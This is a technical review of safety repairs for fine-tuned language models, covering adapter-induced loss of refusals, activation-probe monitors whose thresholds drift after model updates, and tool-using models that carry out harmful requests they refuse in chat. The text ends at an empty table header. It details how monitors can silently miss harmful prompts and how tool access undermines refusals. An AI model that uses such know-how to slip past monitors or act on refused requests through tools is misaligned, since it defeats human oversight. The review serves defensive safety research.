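In the reported results, Llama-3.1-8B refused 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench after training on AG News, a task that involves sorting news stories into categories. LSSF raised the refusal rate to 100%, while accuracy on AG News fell from 86% to 85%. For Qwen2.5-7B, LSSF raised the refusal rate from 9% to 100% and accuracy from 91% to 92%.

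The 4% and 9% probably exaggerate the danger before the repair. A model trained to name news categories might respond to a harmful request with a category, which is neither a refusal nor harmful help. The 100% may exaggerate the repair's success, because accuracy on news stories doesn't show whether the model now refuses ordinary questions about medicine or crime. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* describes a repair that raised the refusal of harmful requests to 98% but also made the model refuse 66% of harmless ones.

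When the repair is made can also matter. ROSI, a method from Abu Shairah and colleagues, strengthens refusal through a small change to the weights. When they applied it to Llama-2-7B-Chat after the Dolly adapter, refusal recovered only from 82.7% to 85.5%. When they applied it before training the adapter, refusal stayed at 98.6%. An owner who trains adapters in-house can therefore apply ROSI to the backbone before training, but a downloaded adapter has already been trained.

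### Translating an unsafe adapter into a safe one

Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE and LSSF all use an aligned version of the backbone as a reference. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a base model that has never had safety training. This base model has no refusals for an adapter to weaken, so the safety of the combined model depends entirely on the adapter. The paper's method, neural weight translation, tries to turn a finished adapter into the one its publisher would have produced with safety examples in the training data.

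For each base model, ten adapters were trained in each of eight fields, such as medicine, law and chemistry. A matching set was trained on the same data plus safety examples. Averaged over seven base models, the attack success rate was 69.8% with the ordinary adapters and 1.4% with those trained with safety examples.

A neural network then learns from these pairs to predict the safe weights from the unsafe ones. A single network turned out to face a difficult choice. One version made small corrections and kept the adapter's knowledge, but left many harmful answers. Another produced more refusals by moving all adapters to nearly the same place, and the models lost 23 points of accuracy on questions in their field. The final method mixes the two outputs for each matrix:

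W_new = (1 − g) W_careful + g W_strong

A small third network chooses g, between 0 and 1, from simple statistics of the matrix such as its mean and variance.

On new adapters, the translation lowered the average attack success rate from about 70% to 13%. Accuracy on questions in the adapter's field fell by 3.7 points, close to the 2.8-point drop with the real safe adapters. The translator also worked on fields outside its training data. When Arazzi and colleagues left a field out, the share of answers that one safety classifier flagged as harmful rose by 0.7 to 6.7 points.

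Adapters from other publishers were harder to make safe. On 14 adapters from the Hugging Face Hub, the share of coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve improved and two got slightly worse. Five of the 14 were made for chat models but were tested on base models, so their results don't show how they would behave in their intended setting.

Because of the assumption about the base model, the translation results don't cover owners who add an adapter to a chat model and want to keep the refusals it already has. The assumption also makes the comparison with older repairs uneven. Safe LoRA lowered the attack success rate only from 71% to 54% in this setting, but its rule relies on an aligned backbone, and the backbone here has little alignment.

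Arazzi and colleagues give another reason why fixed corrections might fail. They compared Qwen2.5-7B adapters from different fields, looking at the weight changes that turn each unsafe adapter into its safe partner. The average cosine similarity between fields was 0.028, so the changes were almost unrelated. They conclude that no single direction can repair every adapter. Separate training runs do find different corrections, but one correction might still work in several fields, because many different weight changes can produce the same refusals.

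### SafeGene, a safety adapter for later fine-tunes

Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) directly test such a reusable correction in *SafeGene*. They consider an owner who fine-tunes a model repeatedly as new data arrives. They train one safety adapter for the original model and add it to each later version.

The adapter learns from two copies of the model, the aligned original and a copy with weakened safety. Training teaches the weakened copy, with the adapter attached, to give the original's safe responses to harmful requests and normal answers to harmless ones. Wang, Kou and colleagues then measure how strongly each layer responds to the two kinds of request and score the layer by

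c = μ_harmful − γμ_harmless

where each μ is the average size of the layer's output and γ is a weight. They keep the adapter in the 70% of layers with the highest scores, to limit side effects on harmless requests. In each of these layers, a fine-tuned model receives

ΔW = αΔW_safe

The update ΔW_safe stays fixed, and only the single number α adapts to the new model, using 64 harmful and 64 harmless examples.

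SafeGene was tested on five models and four tasks. Fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate from 32.2% to 39.9%, although it lowered the rate in a few cases, such as when GLM-4-9B was fine-tuned on AG News. SafeGene brought the average down to 28.4%, with reductions ranging from 4.4 points on Llama-3-8B to 21.5 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy on the tasks stayed at about 90%.

Adjusting α contributed little. When Wang, Kou and colleagues left every α at 1 on Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate was only 1.0 to 1.6 points higher. Nearly all of the effect came from the fixed correction, so one correction worked for several tasks, at least on a model that already refuses harmful requests.

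SafeGene also did better than the older repairs in this test. On two sets of harmful requests, the average rate for the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B was 47.5%. Safe LoRA lowered it to 40.6%, SafeMERGE to 37.8% and SafeGene to 33.8%, slightly below the original model's 35.4%.

The absolute attack success rates depend heavily on the judge. The main judge, a classifier called Beaver-dam-7B, gave Qwen2.5-7B an average rate of 31.7% before fine-tuning, 42.9% after it and 32.5% with SafeGene. A second judge, the language model Qwen3.5-Flash, checked 2,400 responses for each version and counted 56, 80 and 11 successful attacks, or 2.3%, 3.3% and 0.5%. The fine-tuned model without SafeGene had the highest rate under both judges. With SafeGene, the rate was close to the original model's under the main judge but well below it under the second.

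SafeGene is also less portable than the word "transferable" in the paper's title might suggest. Wang, Kou and colleagues made a separate adapter for each of the five models and moved it only between fine-tuned versions of that model. They did not, for example, move an adapter from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.

### Exchanging safety vectors between two model sizes

A test by Abu Shairah and colleagues does move a safety measure to a different backbone. ROSI begins with the average internal state for harmful requests and subtracts the average for harmless ones. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the safety vector s. The method then changes every matrix W that writes to the model's hidden state, the running vector that each layer reads and updates:

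W′ = W + αs w̄ᵀ

where w̄ is the average of W's rows. For an input x, the output becomes Wx + α(w̄ · x)s, so the change pushes the hidden state along the safety vector. Fifty harmful and fifty harmless requests are enough to compute s.

A vector fits another model only if both models' hidden states have the same length. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B meet this condition, so Abu Shairah and colleagues applied each model's vector to the other. The table gives attack success rates on three public test sets.

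| Model and test | No safety vector | Own vector | Other model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, DAN | 32.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 14B, HarmBench | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 14B, WildJailbreak | 81.2% | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| 32B, DAN | 42.0% | 21.7% | 28.7% |
| 32B, HarmBench | 18.4% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| 32B, WildJailbreak | 83.3% | 72.6% | 76.9% |

The smaller model does at least as well with the larger model's vector as with its own. In the larger model, the smaller model's vector achieves 60% to 95% of the reduction that the larger model's own vector produces. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests change by about two points at most.

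This is the best evidence here that a safety measure can move between separate backbones without a fitted mapping like the one Poppi and colleagues used for text encoders. It is surprising because two models could encode the same information along entirely different axes of the hidden state, so a direction that leads to refusal in one would have no special meaning in the other. The result suggests that these two models' axes partly coincide, perhaps because the same developer trained them in similar ways.

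A control with a random vector of the same length would help to test this explanation, as would the cosine similarity between the two safety vectors, but Abu Shairah and colleagues report neither. They also don't report how often the models refused harmless requests after the exchange. With a model's own vector, ROSI usually had little effect on how many harmless requests the model answered, but the smallest Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) answered 7 points fewer.

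### What the models must share

Each method requires a different degree of similarity between the old model and the new one.

| What the owner reuses | What must match | What the tests varied |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMERGE's safe adapter | The backbone and the layers with adapters | The task |
| A weight translator | The base model, and normally the adapter's rank (32) | The adapter, its field and its publisher |
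| A SafeGene adapter | The architecture and the places where adapters attach | The task, on fine-tunes of one model |
| A ROSI safety vector | The length of the hidden state | The model's size, within Qwen2.5 |

The middle column lists what makes reuse mechanically possible. The owner can add a vector if the models share a hidden size, and can attach an adapter to the corresponding layers if they share an architecture. Neither condition ensures that the new weights respond as the old ones did. Shared ancestry is a better reason to expect this, because a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and often stays close to them. Nearly all the successful tests of adapters rely on shared ancestry.

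None of these tests moves a finished safety adapter from one release of a model to the next, as an owner would want to do after an upgrade, or between unrelated families such as Llama and Qwen. The SafeGene tests also leave out long conversations, languages other than the main one, and systems with tools. Until someone tests these cases, the owner of an upgraded backbone should expect to retrain the safety adapter.

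### Combined adapters and the argument from open models

Most of these tests use one task adapter at a time, but many systems load several. Researchers have shown that adapters that pass a safety test individually can remove a model's refusals when loaded together, so testing each adapter alone does not cover combinations. The number of combinations grows quickly as adapters are added.

One reply is that such failures add no new risk, because anyone who wants harmful answers can already download an open base model that was never trained to refuse and doesn't need to merge adapters.

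This reply is somewhat persuasive for a person who runs a model privately and wants it to answer everything. Withholding an adapter from that person would achieve little if an equally capable base model is available. But the argument is incomplete even in this case, because an adapter may add specialist knowledge that the base model lacks. Arazzi and colleagues point to this danger with medical adapters, which can make harmful answers both more likely and more expert.

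The existence of other unsafe models doesn't help a company that deploys a chat model because it refuses harmful requests. If the company adds an adapter to Llama-3.1-8B to improve its general answers, and the attack success rate rises from under 1% to more than 34%, as it did with the Alpaca adapters, its customers are now using a less safe product than the one it tested. The company may not know that the model has become less safe.

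A hosting service that lets customers load their own adapters is in a similar position. It can't inspect every training set, and its safety claims apply to the combined model it runs. For a deployer who starts from a base model, the reply is partly correct because the adapter removes no refusals, but the deployer still has to add refusals before offering the model to the public.

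## Activation monitors left in place when the model changes

Cao and colleagues used linear classifiers, in effect activation probes, to separate harmful from harmless requests. The classifiers still worked after an adapter had weakened a model's refusals, so a company whose adapter has the same effect might hope that its own probe will keep working too.

Google runs probes in Gemini to detect requests that would help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that judges the same requests. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation.

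Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error by combining a probe with a language model. The system passes a request if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. The language model judges only the requests in between, about 8% of the total. An update that shifts the scores would therefore change which requests the system flags and how many it sends to the language model, which takes more compute than the probe.

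A probe can also fail when the prompts change but the model stays the same. According to the research summary *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, linear probes that Google trained on short prompts missed 99% of harmful requests in long prompts, while Google's best new design missed 3%. Tests of component swaps change the model and keep the prompts fixed.

### Training a probe and freezing it

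To train a linear probe, a developer runs labelled prompts through the model and records its hidden state at one layer. Some developers use the state at a single token, and others average over many tokens. They usually standardise each number in this vector by subtracting its mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. Logistic regression then finds weights w and an offset b for the score

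s(x) = w · z(x) + b

where z(x) is the standardised vector for prompt x. Harmful prompts should get high scores.

The developer next runs a separate set of harmless prompts through the model and picks a threshold T so that about 1% of them score at or above it. With 1,000 harmless prompts, T lies near the tenth-highest score. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) trained each probe on 3,200 prompts and set T on another 1,000 or 5,000.

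When the model changes, a frozen monitor keeps its weights, offset, means and standard deviations, choice of layer, and threshold. Only the hidden states come from the new model. The software will run without an error as long as the new hidden states have the same length.

### AUROC after twelve kinds of update

Duan trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to monitor for four things: harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse.

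The twelve updates included five kinds of quantization and three LoRA adapters, which Duan trained for general instructions, for safety and for removing personal information from text. Three more were the same adapters merged into the model's weights. The last was a safety adapter made with QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on a model already quantized to 4 bits. Duan read activations from six layers and trained five versions of each probe on different data samples. Three kinds of quantization were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 test cells, each a combination of model, monitor, update, layer and sample.

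| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the kind | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, loaded separately | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization is meant to reproduce a model's outputs with fewer bits, so it tends to leave the internal states almost unchanged. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) supports this, reporting that compressing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 or 4 bits changed the internal separation for safety concepts by at most 4.4%. Fine-tuning is meant to change the outputs, so it isn't constrained to preserve the internal states.

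Merging an adapter makes no real difference because the model uses W + BA either way. QLoRA appears to do the most damage, but the training data could explain part of the gap, because the QLoRA row covers only a safety adapter while the LoRA rows average over adapters for three purposes.

The monitors differed as much as the updates did.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
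|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% |

The privacy monitor fell below 0.70 so often partly because it started closest to that value. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates had also trained the model to handle personal information differently. Duan suggests another reason, which is that a detail such as a phone number may occupy directions in which the hidden state varies little, and fine-tuning can easily disturb those directions.

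These percentages are less precise than they look. Five versions of the same probe tend to give similar results, and the fine-tuning rows depend on only four trained adapters per model. The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough to hold despite these limits, but the exact rates could change considerably with other adapters.

### Why retraining and realignment work

A frozen probe can fail on an updated model that still encodes the information the probe was trained to detect. Suppose harmful prompts have the hidden state (2, 0), harmless ones have (−2, 0), and the probe reads only the first number. If an update rotates every state by 90 degrees, the two groups move to (0, 2) and (0, −2). The old probe now reads 0 for both, but a new probe that reads the second number separates them perfectly.

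More generally, let the update change each state h to h′ = Mh, where M is an invertible matrix. A new probe with weights

w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀ w

gives w′ · h′ = w · h, which is exactly the old score. Retraining can find such weights from labelled prompts. In a sample of 42 cells, Duan's retrained probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC, so most of the loss came from the probe reading the wrong direction.

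Research on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into interpretable features, also fits this explanation. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that a base model's features stay relevant after fine-tuning but activate in different patterns.

Retraining the probe doesn't always recover so much. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested probes for information stated in the prompt as a model went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score of a frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and refitting the probe on the updated model brought the score back up to only 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. These probes did not monitor a safety condition, but the result suggests that an update can make some information harder for any linear probe to read.

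Realignment keeps the old probe and translates the new model's states for it. The owner runs the same prompts through both models and fits a matrix A that minimises

Σᵢ ‖A h′ᵢ − hᵢ‖²

where hᵢ and h′ᵢ are the old and new states for prompt i. The probe then reads A h′. In the example with two numbers, A turns the states back by 90 degrees. Nobody has to label the prompts, because the fit only needs to know which two states belong to the same prompt. One matrix can serve every probe at that layer, but the owner needs the old model or its stored activations.

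Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. The criterion was lenient, counting a repair if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought the score above 0.70, but the reported scores are more convincing. The privacy monitor returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and the monitor for harmful requests ended slightly above its original 0.951. Matrices fitted on mismatched pairs made the probes much worse, so the benefit came from matching the two models' states.

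*Fighting the Drift*, an anonymous 2026 paper that Shire and Kim summarise, reports a less favourable result. It followed probes through successive stages of post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Realignment closed much of the gap to a retrained probe, but the realigned probe sometimes still did worse than a retrained one, or worse than the original probe left unchanged.

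### The old threshold on a new model

Shire and Kim kept the threshold fixed as well as the probe, because AUROC doesn't measure how many harmless requests the old threshold now flags.

The tests covered 16 updates between publicly released models. Seven started from a base model, and in six of these the new version was the developer's chat model. The other nine were mostly new releases of chat models or later steps in their post-training. Two updates were also tested with a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 tests.

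With a target of 1%, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests, fell to about a twentieth of its old value in one, and stayed between half and double its old value in the other seven. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes counted as stale by Duan's criteria. The table shows six of the tests.

| Update | False-positive rate, new relative to old | Harmful prompts flagged, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
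|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 times | 39.6%, then 79.1% | 0.917, then 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 times | 41.3%, then 68.1% | 0.920, then 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 times | 42.0%, then 57.0% | 0.916, then 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 times | 37.1%, then 42.7% | 0.909, then 0.913 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, both chat | 1.2 times | 73.2%, then 74.1% | 0.978, then 0.977 |
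| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 times | 73.8%, then 36.5% | 0.978, then 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 is an average of ratios from many random splits of the prompts, so it differs from 15.12 divided by 1.01.) A service with a million harmless requests would get about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The probe also caught twice as many harmful prompts, so someone who checks only the detection rate might mistake the change for an improvement.

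The last row shows a more dangerous failure. The monitor missed about a quarter of harmful prompts before the update and nearly two thirds after it, while false alarms almost disappeared. Staff would see fewer alerts and could easily conclude that users were behaving better. This happened in only one of the 18 tests, which is too few cases to reliably estimate how common such failures are.

Updates that started from a base model usually moved the rate more than later updates did. But Shire and Kim also used different prompt formats for the two groups, either raw text or each model's chat format, so the kind of update may not be the cause. The choice of tokens also matters. When they read only the last token of the chat format and chose the layer again, two updates that had stayed within the limits or raised the rate cut it by more than half.

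Safety training can disturb the monitor. Shire and Kim trained one LoRA adapter for Mistral-7B on the general instructions in Alpaca and another on safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF. After 100 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.4 times its target with the Alpaca adapter and 10.5 times with the safety adapter. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe associates with harm. Each adapter came from a single training run, but the gap was also large after 25 and 400 steps.

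Activation monitors are especially likely to flag harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A probe at a middle layer of Mistral-7B flagged 5.3% of 250 such prompts from XSTest when run on the base model and 48.0% when run on the chat model.

### Why an AUROC check misses the change

If an update changes every score s to as + c, with a greater than zero, the order of the scores stays the same and so does AUROC. But the share of harmless prompts above the old threshold becomes

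P(as + c ≥ T) = P(s ≥ (T − c)/a)

Suppose a probe's scores on harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.326 then flags 1% of those prompts. If scores on harmful prompts have the same spread but a mean of 3, the probe flags 75% of harmful prompts and has an AUROC of 0.983.

An update now multiplies every score by 1.2 and adds 0.5. A prompt reaches the old threshold if its original score was at least (2.326 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.522. About 6.4% of harmless prompts and 93% of harmful ones do, and AUROC is unchanged at 0.983.

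The opposite shift is just as hard to detect. If the update multiplies the scores by 0.9 and subtracts 0.5, a prompt needs an original score of 3.14 to reach the old threshold. The monitor then flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless prompts and only 44% of harmful ones.

Real updates often behave like this example. Shire and Kim took the old scores of harmless prompts, shifted and stretched them to match the mean and standard deviation after the update, and counted how many reached the threshold. This estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 57 of 63 tests from the second group of updates, including 17 of the 22 tests where the rate had clearly moved. Shifting the scores without stretching them was less accurate, so an owner needs to know how the spread changed as well as the mean.

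The owner can use the same idea to check the monitor without labelled harmful prompts. They score stored harmless prompts with both models and use the two means and standard deviations to estimate the new false-positive rate. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, this check caught about 92% of cases where the rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught about 2%. Counting the stored prompts that scored above the threshold worked about as well as the estimate.

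### Why the studies disagree about AUROC

Duan often found large losses of AUROC after LoRA training, with a median change of −0.037. Shire and Kim found almost none, with a median change of about −0.009. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports results closer to Duan's. According to Shire and Kim, its standard probes lost an average of 5 to 10 percentage points after LoRA training on refusals.

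Shire and Kim do not explain the gap, but a plausible cause is that the probes use different tokens. Duan used the last token of the chat-formatted prompt. If the format includes the marker that opens the assistant's turn, that token is where Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning shrinks the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Shire and Kim averaged over the prompt's tokens, and that average should depend less on how the answer begins.

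*Represented but misread* (2026) supports this explanation with probes that predict who wrote a text. The probes transferred between base models and their post-trained versions with little loss when they read activations from the text itself, but less well when they read activations at the position where the model forms its answer.

The quality of the original probe may matter too. Shire and Kim used 3,200 training prompts and chose the best layer, while Duan used at most about 600 and averaged over six fixed layers. Researchers could test this directly by training both kinds of probe on the same model and applying the same adapter.

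### From a base model to its distilled successors

Distilling a model into a reasoning model changes it more than most LoRA training does. DeepSeek made its distilled models by training existing base models on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1. This training teaches the models to reason step by step, whereas few-step image generators are distilled to produce an image in fewer steps.

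In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained a probe for unsafe requests on each of four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to the DeepSeek distillation of its base model and to the developer's own chat version.

On XSTest, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 on the distilled models and between −0.006 and +0.027 on the chat models. On a second set of prompts that Tsatsos had not used for training, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The probes ranked prompts about as well as before, even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees.

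A large angle can have a small effect because the probe reads only the part of each state that lies along its own weights. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two normal distributions with equal spread. The distance between their means, measured in standard deviations, is

d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If turning by an angle θ is the only change, the old probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation. A new probe trained on the distilled Llama model had an AUROC of 0.930. At 35 degrees, the old probe should keep 82% of that separation, which lowers AUROC only to about 0.886. Its actual score was 0.897.

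Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) were much more pessimistic in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. When they disturbed the embeddings that a safety classifier reads by an angle of about one degree, its AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. However, they simulated the disturbance, while Tsatsos measured the effects of real training. The simulation shows that a small change in an unfavourable direction could ruin some classifiers, but it is a poor predictor of what ordinary updates do.

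Tsatsos concludes that owners can reuse these probes, which is reasonable for ranking requests but not for keeping the same thresholds. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Tsatsos didn't set this threshold to achieve a particular false-positive rate, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Shire and Kim's, but they show the same problem.

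*The Base Case*, an anonymous October 2026 paper that Shire and Kim describe, found this combination in two other model families, OLMo-3 and Apertus. It reports that probes trained on the base model withstand post-training and fine-tuning better than probes trained on later versions. The base-model probes' rankings survived, but a threshold set for 5% false positives drifted. The threshold drifted less after updates to an already post-trained model than after updates to the base model.

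The longest-lasting probe may not be the most accurate. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) used OLMo-3 to test probes that detect whether a statement is true. Probes trained on the post-trained versions made fewer errors than those trained on the base model, regardless of how many labelled examples they had. Tsatsos found a similar advantage of 0.003 to 0.052 in AUROC for probes trained on the successors. Sahoo and colleagues again disagree, reporting that instruction-tuned models separate the two classes 20% worse than base models. An owner who expects frequent updates might accept a slightly less accurate base-model probe, but has less reason to if they can retrain the probe after each update.

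### Probes that measure angles to reference prompts

Bakker and Louizos avoid the old model's coordinates altogether. They choose a few hundred reference prompts, called anchors, and describe each new prompt by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors:

angle(u, v) = arccos( u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

The vector u is a prompt's hidden states from all layers, joined end to end, and v is the same for an anchor. With 300 anchors, the probe always receives 300 numbers, whatever the model's width and depth. An update that rotates all the vectors together doesn't change the angles between them, but one that stretches some directions more than others does, so the method does not protect against every update.

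Moving a probe to a new model requires one run over the anchors and no new labels. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to recognise unsafe exchanges and moved them between models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. AUROC fell from 94.9% on the original model to 86.4% after the move on the BeaverTails dataset, and from 87.5% to 83.6% on Toxic-chat. An ordinary probe scored 96.5% and 88.6% on its own model, so using angles lowered AUROC only slightly on the original model.

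These probes also lost less AUROC than standard ones after updates to the same model. They can transfer between model families where a frozen linear probe would fail, although this doesn't always work, even when the new model contains the relevant information. The owner would still have to check the threshold, because AUROC is a poor guide to false alarms for these probes too.

### What each repair restores

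| Repair | What the owner needs | Effect on AUROC | Effect on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Trusted harmless prompts | None | Returns it to the target |
| Realign the activations | The same prompts run through both models | Restores most of any loss | Often leaves it off target |
| Retrain the probe | Labelled prompts run through the new model | Usually restores most of any loss | Depends on the new threshold |

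Resetting the threshold is the simplest repair when the monitor's scores still rank prompts in the same order. The owner runs the stored harmless prompts through the new model and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them reach. In the worked example, the new threshold is 1.2 × 2.326 + 0.5 = 3.291, which restores both the 1% false-positive rate and the 75% detection rate.

On real models, resetting the threshold is sure to restore only the false-positive rate. In the nine tests in their first group, Shire and Kim brought that rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. For Mistral-7B, the detection rate had risen from 39.6% to 79.1% with the old threshold, and resetting the threshold lowered it to 35.1%. That is 4.5 points below the original rate because the monitor ranks the highest-scoring inputs slightly less well after the model changes.

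Realignment does not reliably keep a monitor's false-positive rate on target. Shire and Kim applied it to 27 updates and adapters and kept the old threshold. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a matrix fitted by a form of least squares, and in 13 with a matrix restricted to rotations and reflections. AUROC stayed high in every test, but the probes had needed no repair by that measure. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the exact position of the highest harmless scores, and a matrix that matches most states well can still get those scores wrong.

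The owner of a retrained probe still has to set a new threshold, because the new weights change the scale of the scores. Retraining is worth the labelling work when the old probe ranks inputs less accurately after the model change and realignment doesn't fix this.

Resetting the threshold also depends heavily on the stored prompts. With 1,000 prompts, about ten scores determine a 1% threshold, so a few harmful prompts in the set can raise it and make the monitor miss similar requests. The owner has to control who can change the set. The owner also has to keep the prompts and not just their scores, because scores from the old model can't be used to set a threshold for the new one.

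The prompts should also resemble real requests. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examined thresholds set for 5% false positives on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. Those prompts received lower scores than real users' prompts, so the thresholds were too low and flagged too much ordinary traffic. Setting them on real users' prompts brought the false-positive rate closer to 5%. *The Base Case* likewise found that resetting a threshold restores the rate only if the prompts come from the population used to validate the original threshold.

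Using unlabelled live traffic to reset a monitor's threshold is risky. Shire and Kim chose a new threshold that would flag the same share of traffic as before the update. This worked when 1% of requests were harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the method set the threshold too high, and in the seven tests on one dataset the monitor caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts.

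## Tool-using systems when the model, a tool or a guard changes

A language model with tools can cause harm through its actions as well as its words. An activation monitor covers only the model, but the owner may also replace the tools, their descriptions or the guard.

One example of a tool-using system is an assistant that reads a company's mail and can send replies. Its language model has one tool for reading mail and another for sending it, and is given a short description of what each tool does and which arguments it takes. A separate guard model checks requests or tool calls for harm. The table covers cases where the company changes one part and leaves the others in place.

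| Part | Example of a change | Assumption that may stop holding |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | A newer release | The model refuses harmful requests when it has tools, and ignores instructions written in a stranger's message |
| Tool | The send tool gains a field for blind copies | The company's rules cover everything the tool can do |
| Tool description | The new text recommends copying all mail to an archive | The model reads the same text that the company approved |
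| Guard model | A cheaper classifier | The guard catches what this model lets through, and lets ordinary work pass |

### Refusals in chat and in tool calls

AgentHarm is a public collection of harmful requests that come with tools for carrying them out. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) used it to test eight open models in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They gave each model the same requests in three settings: with no tools, with suitable tools visible but instructions to answer in prose, and with instructions to carry out the request using the tools. The table gives the refusal rates.

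| Model | No tools | Tools visible, answer in prose | Tools visible, carry out the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

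Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B look equally safe in chat, where their refusal rates differ by less than one percentage point, but the rates differ by 68 points when the models are instructed to use the tools. Upgrading from Qwen3-8B to the larger Qwen3-32B barely changes the refusal rate in chat but lowers the refusal rate for tool requests from 53.7% to 29.5%. Moving from the smaller Llama model to the larger one raises that rate, so model size doesn't reliably predict how often a model refuses tool requests.

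Making the tools visible accounts for 23% to 62% of the total drop, even though the model has instructions to answer in prose. A system prompt that encouraged tool use without offering any tools had little effect. Adding a tool may therefore weaken refusals even if the model's weights stay the same.

The team counted refusals slightly differently in each setting. A judge model assessed the chat answers, while in the tool setting the team checked whether the model called the tool that the harmful request needed.

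Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often a model acts on a request that it refused in chat. Their main figure is

divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (requests refused in chat)

This figure covers only requests the model refused in chat, so a low refusal rate can't distort it. A call counts as unsafe if it breaks one of 20 fixed rules, for instance by requesting protected data or leaving out a required approval.

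Five open models each received 384 harmful requests. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B both refused about three quarters of them in chat. With tools, Qwen made an unsafe call for 52% of the requests it had refused, and Llama for 23%. Command R 7B had the lowest share, at 10%, but it made a tool call for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The versions with tools also named the tools in the request, so the wording may explain part of the difference between chat and tool behavior.

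### The same system prompt with six models

Companies often keep their system prompt when they change the model. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested how much protection such a prompt gives. It connected six frontier models of February 2026 to the same simulated tools in fields such as finance and law. The requests were for forbidden actions, and most used known techniques for getting past a model's training. One version of the system prompt reminded the model to check authorisation and privacy before each call, and another encouraged it to use tools freely. The table gives the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

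| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety reminder | Encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
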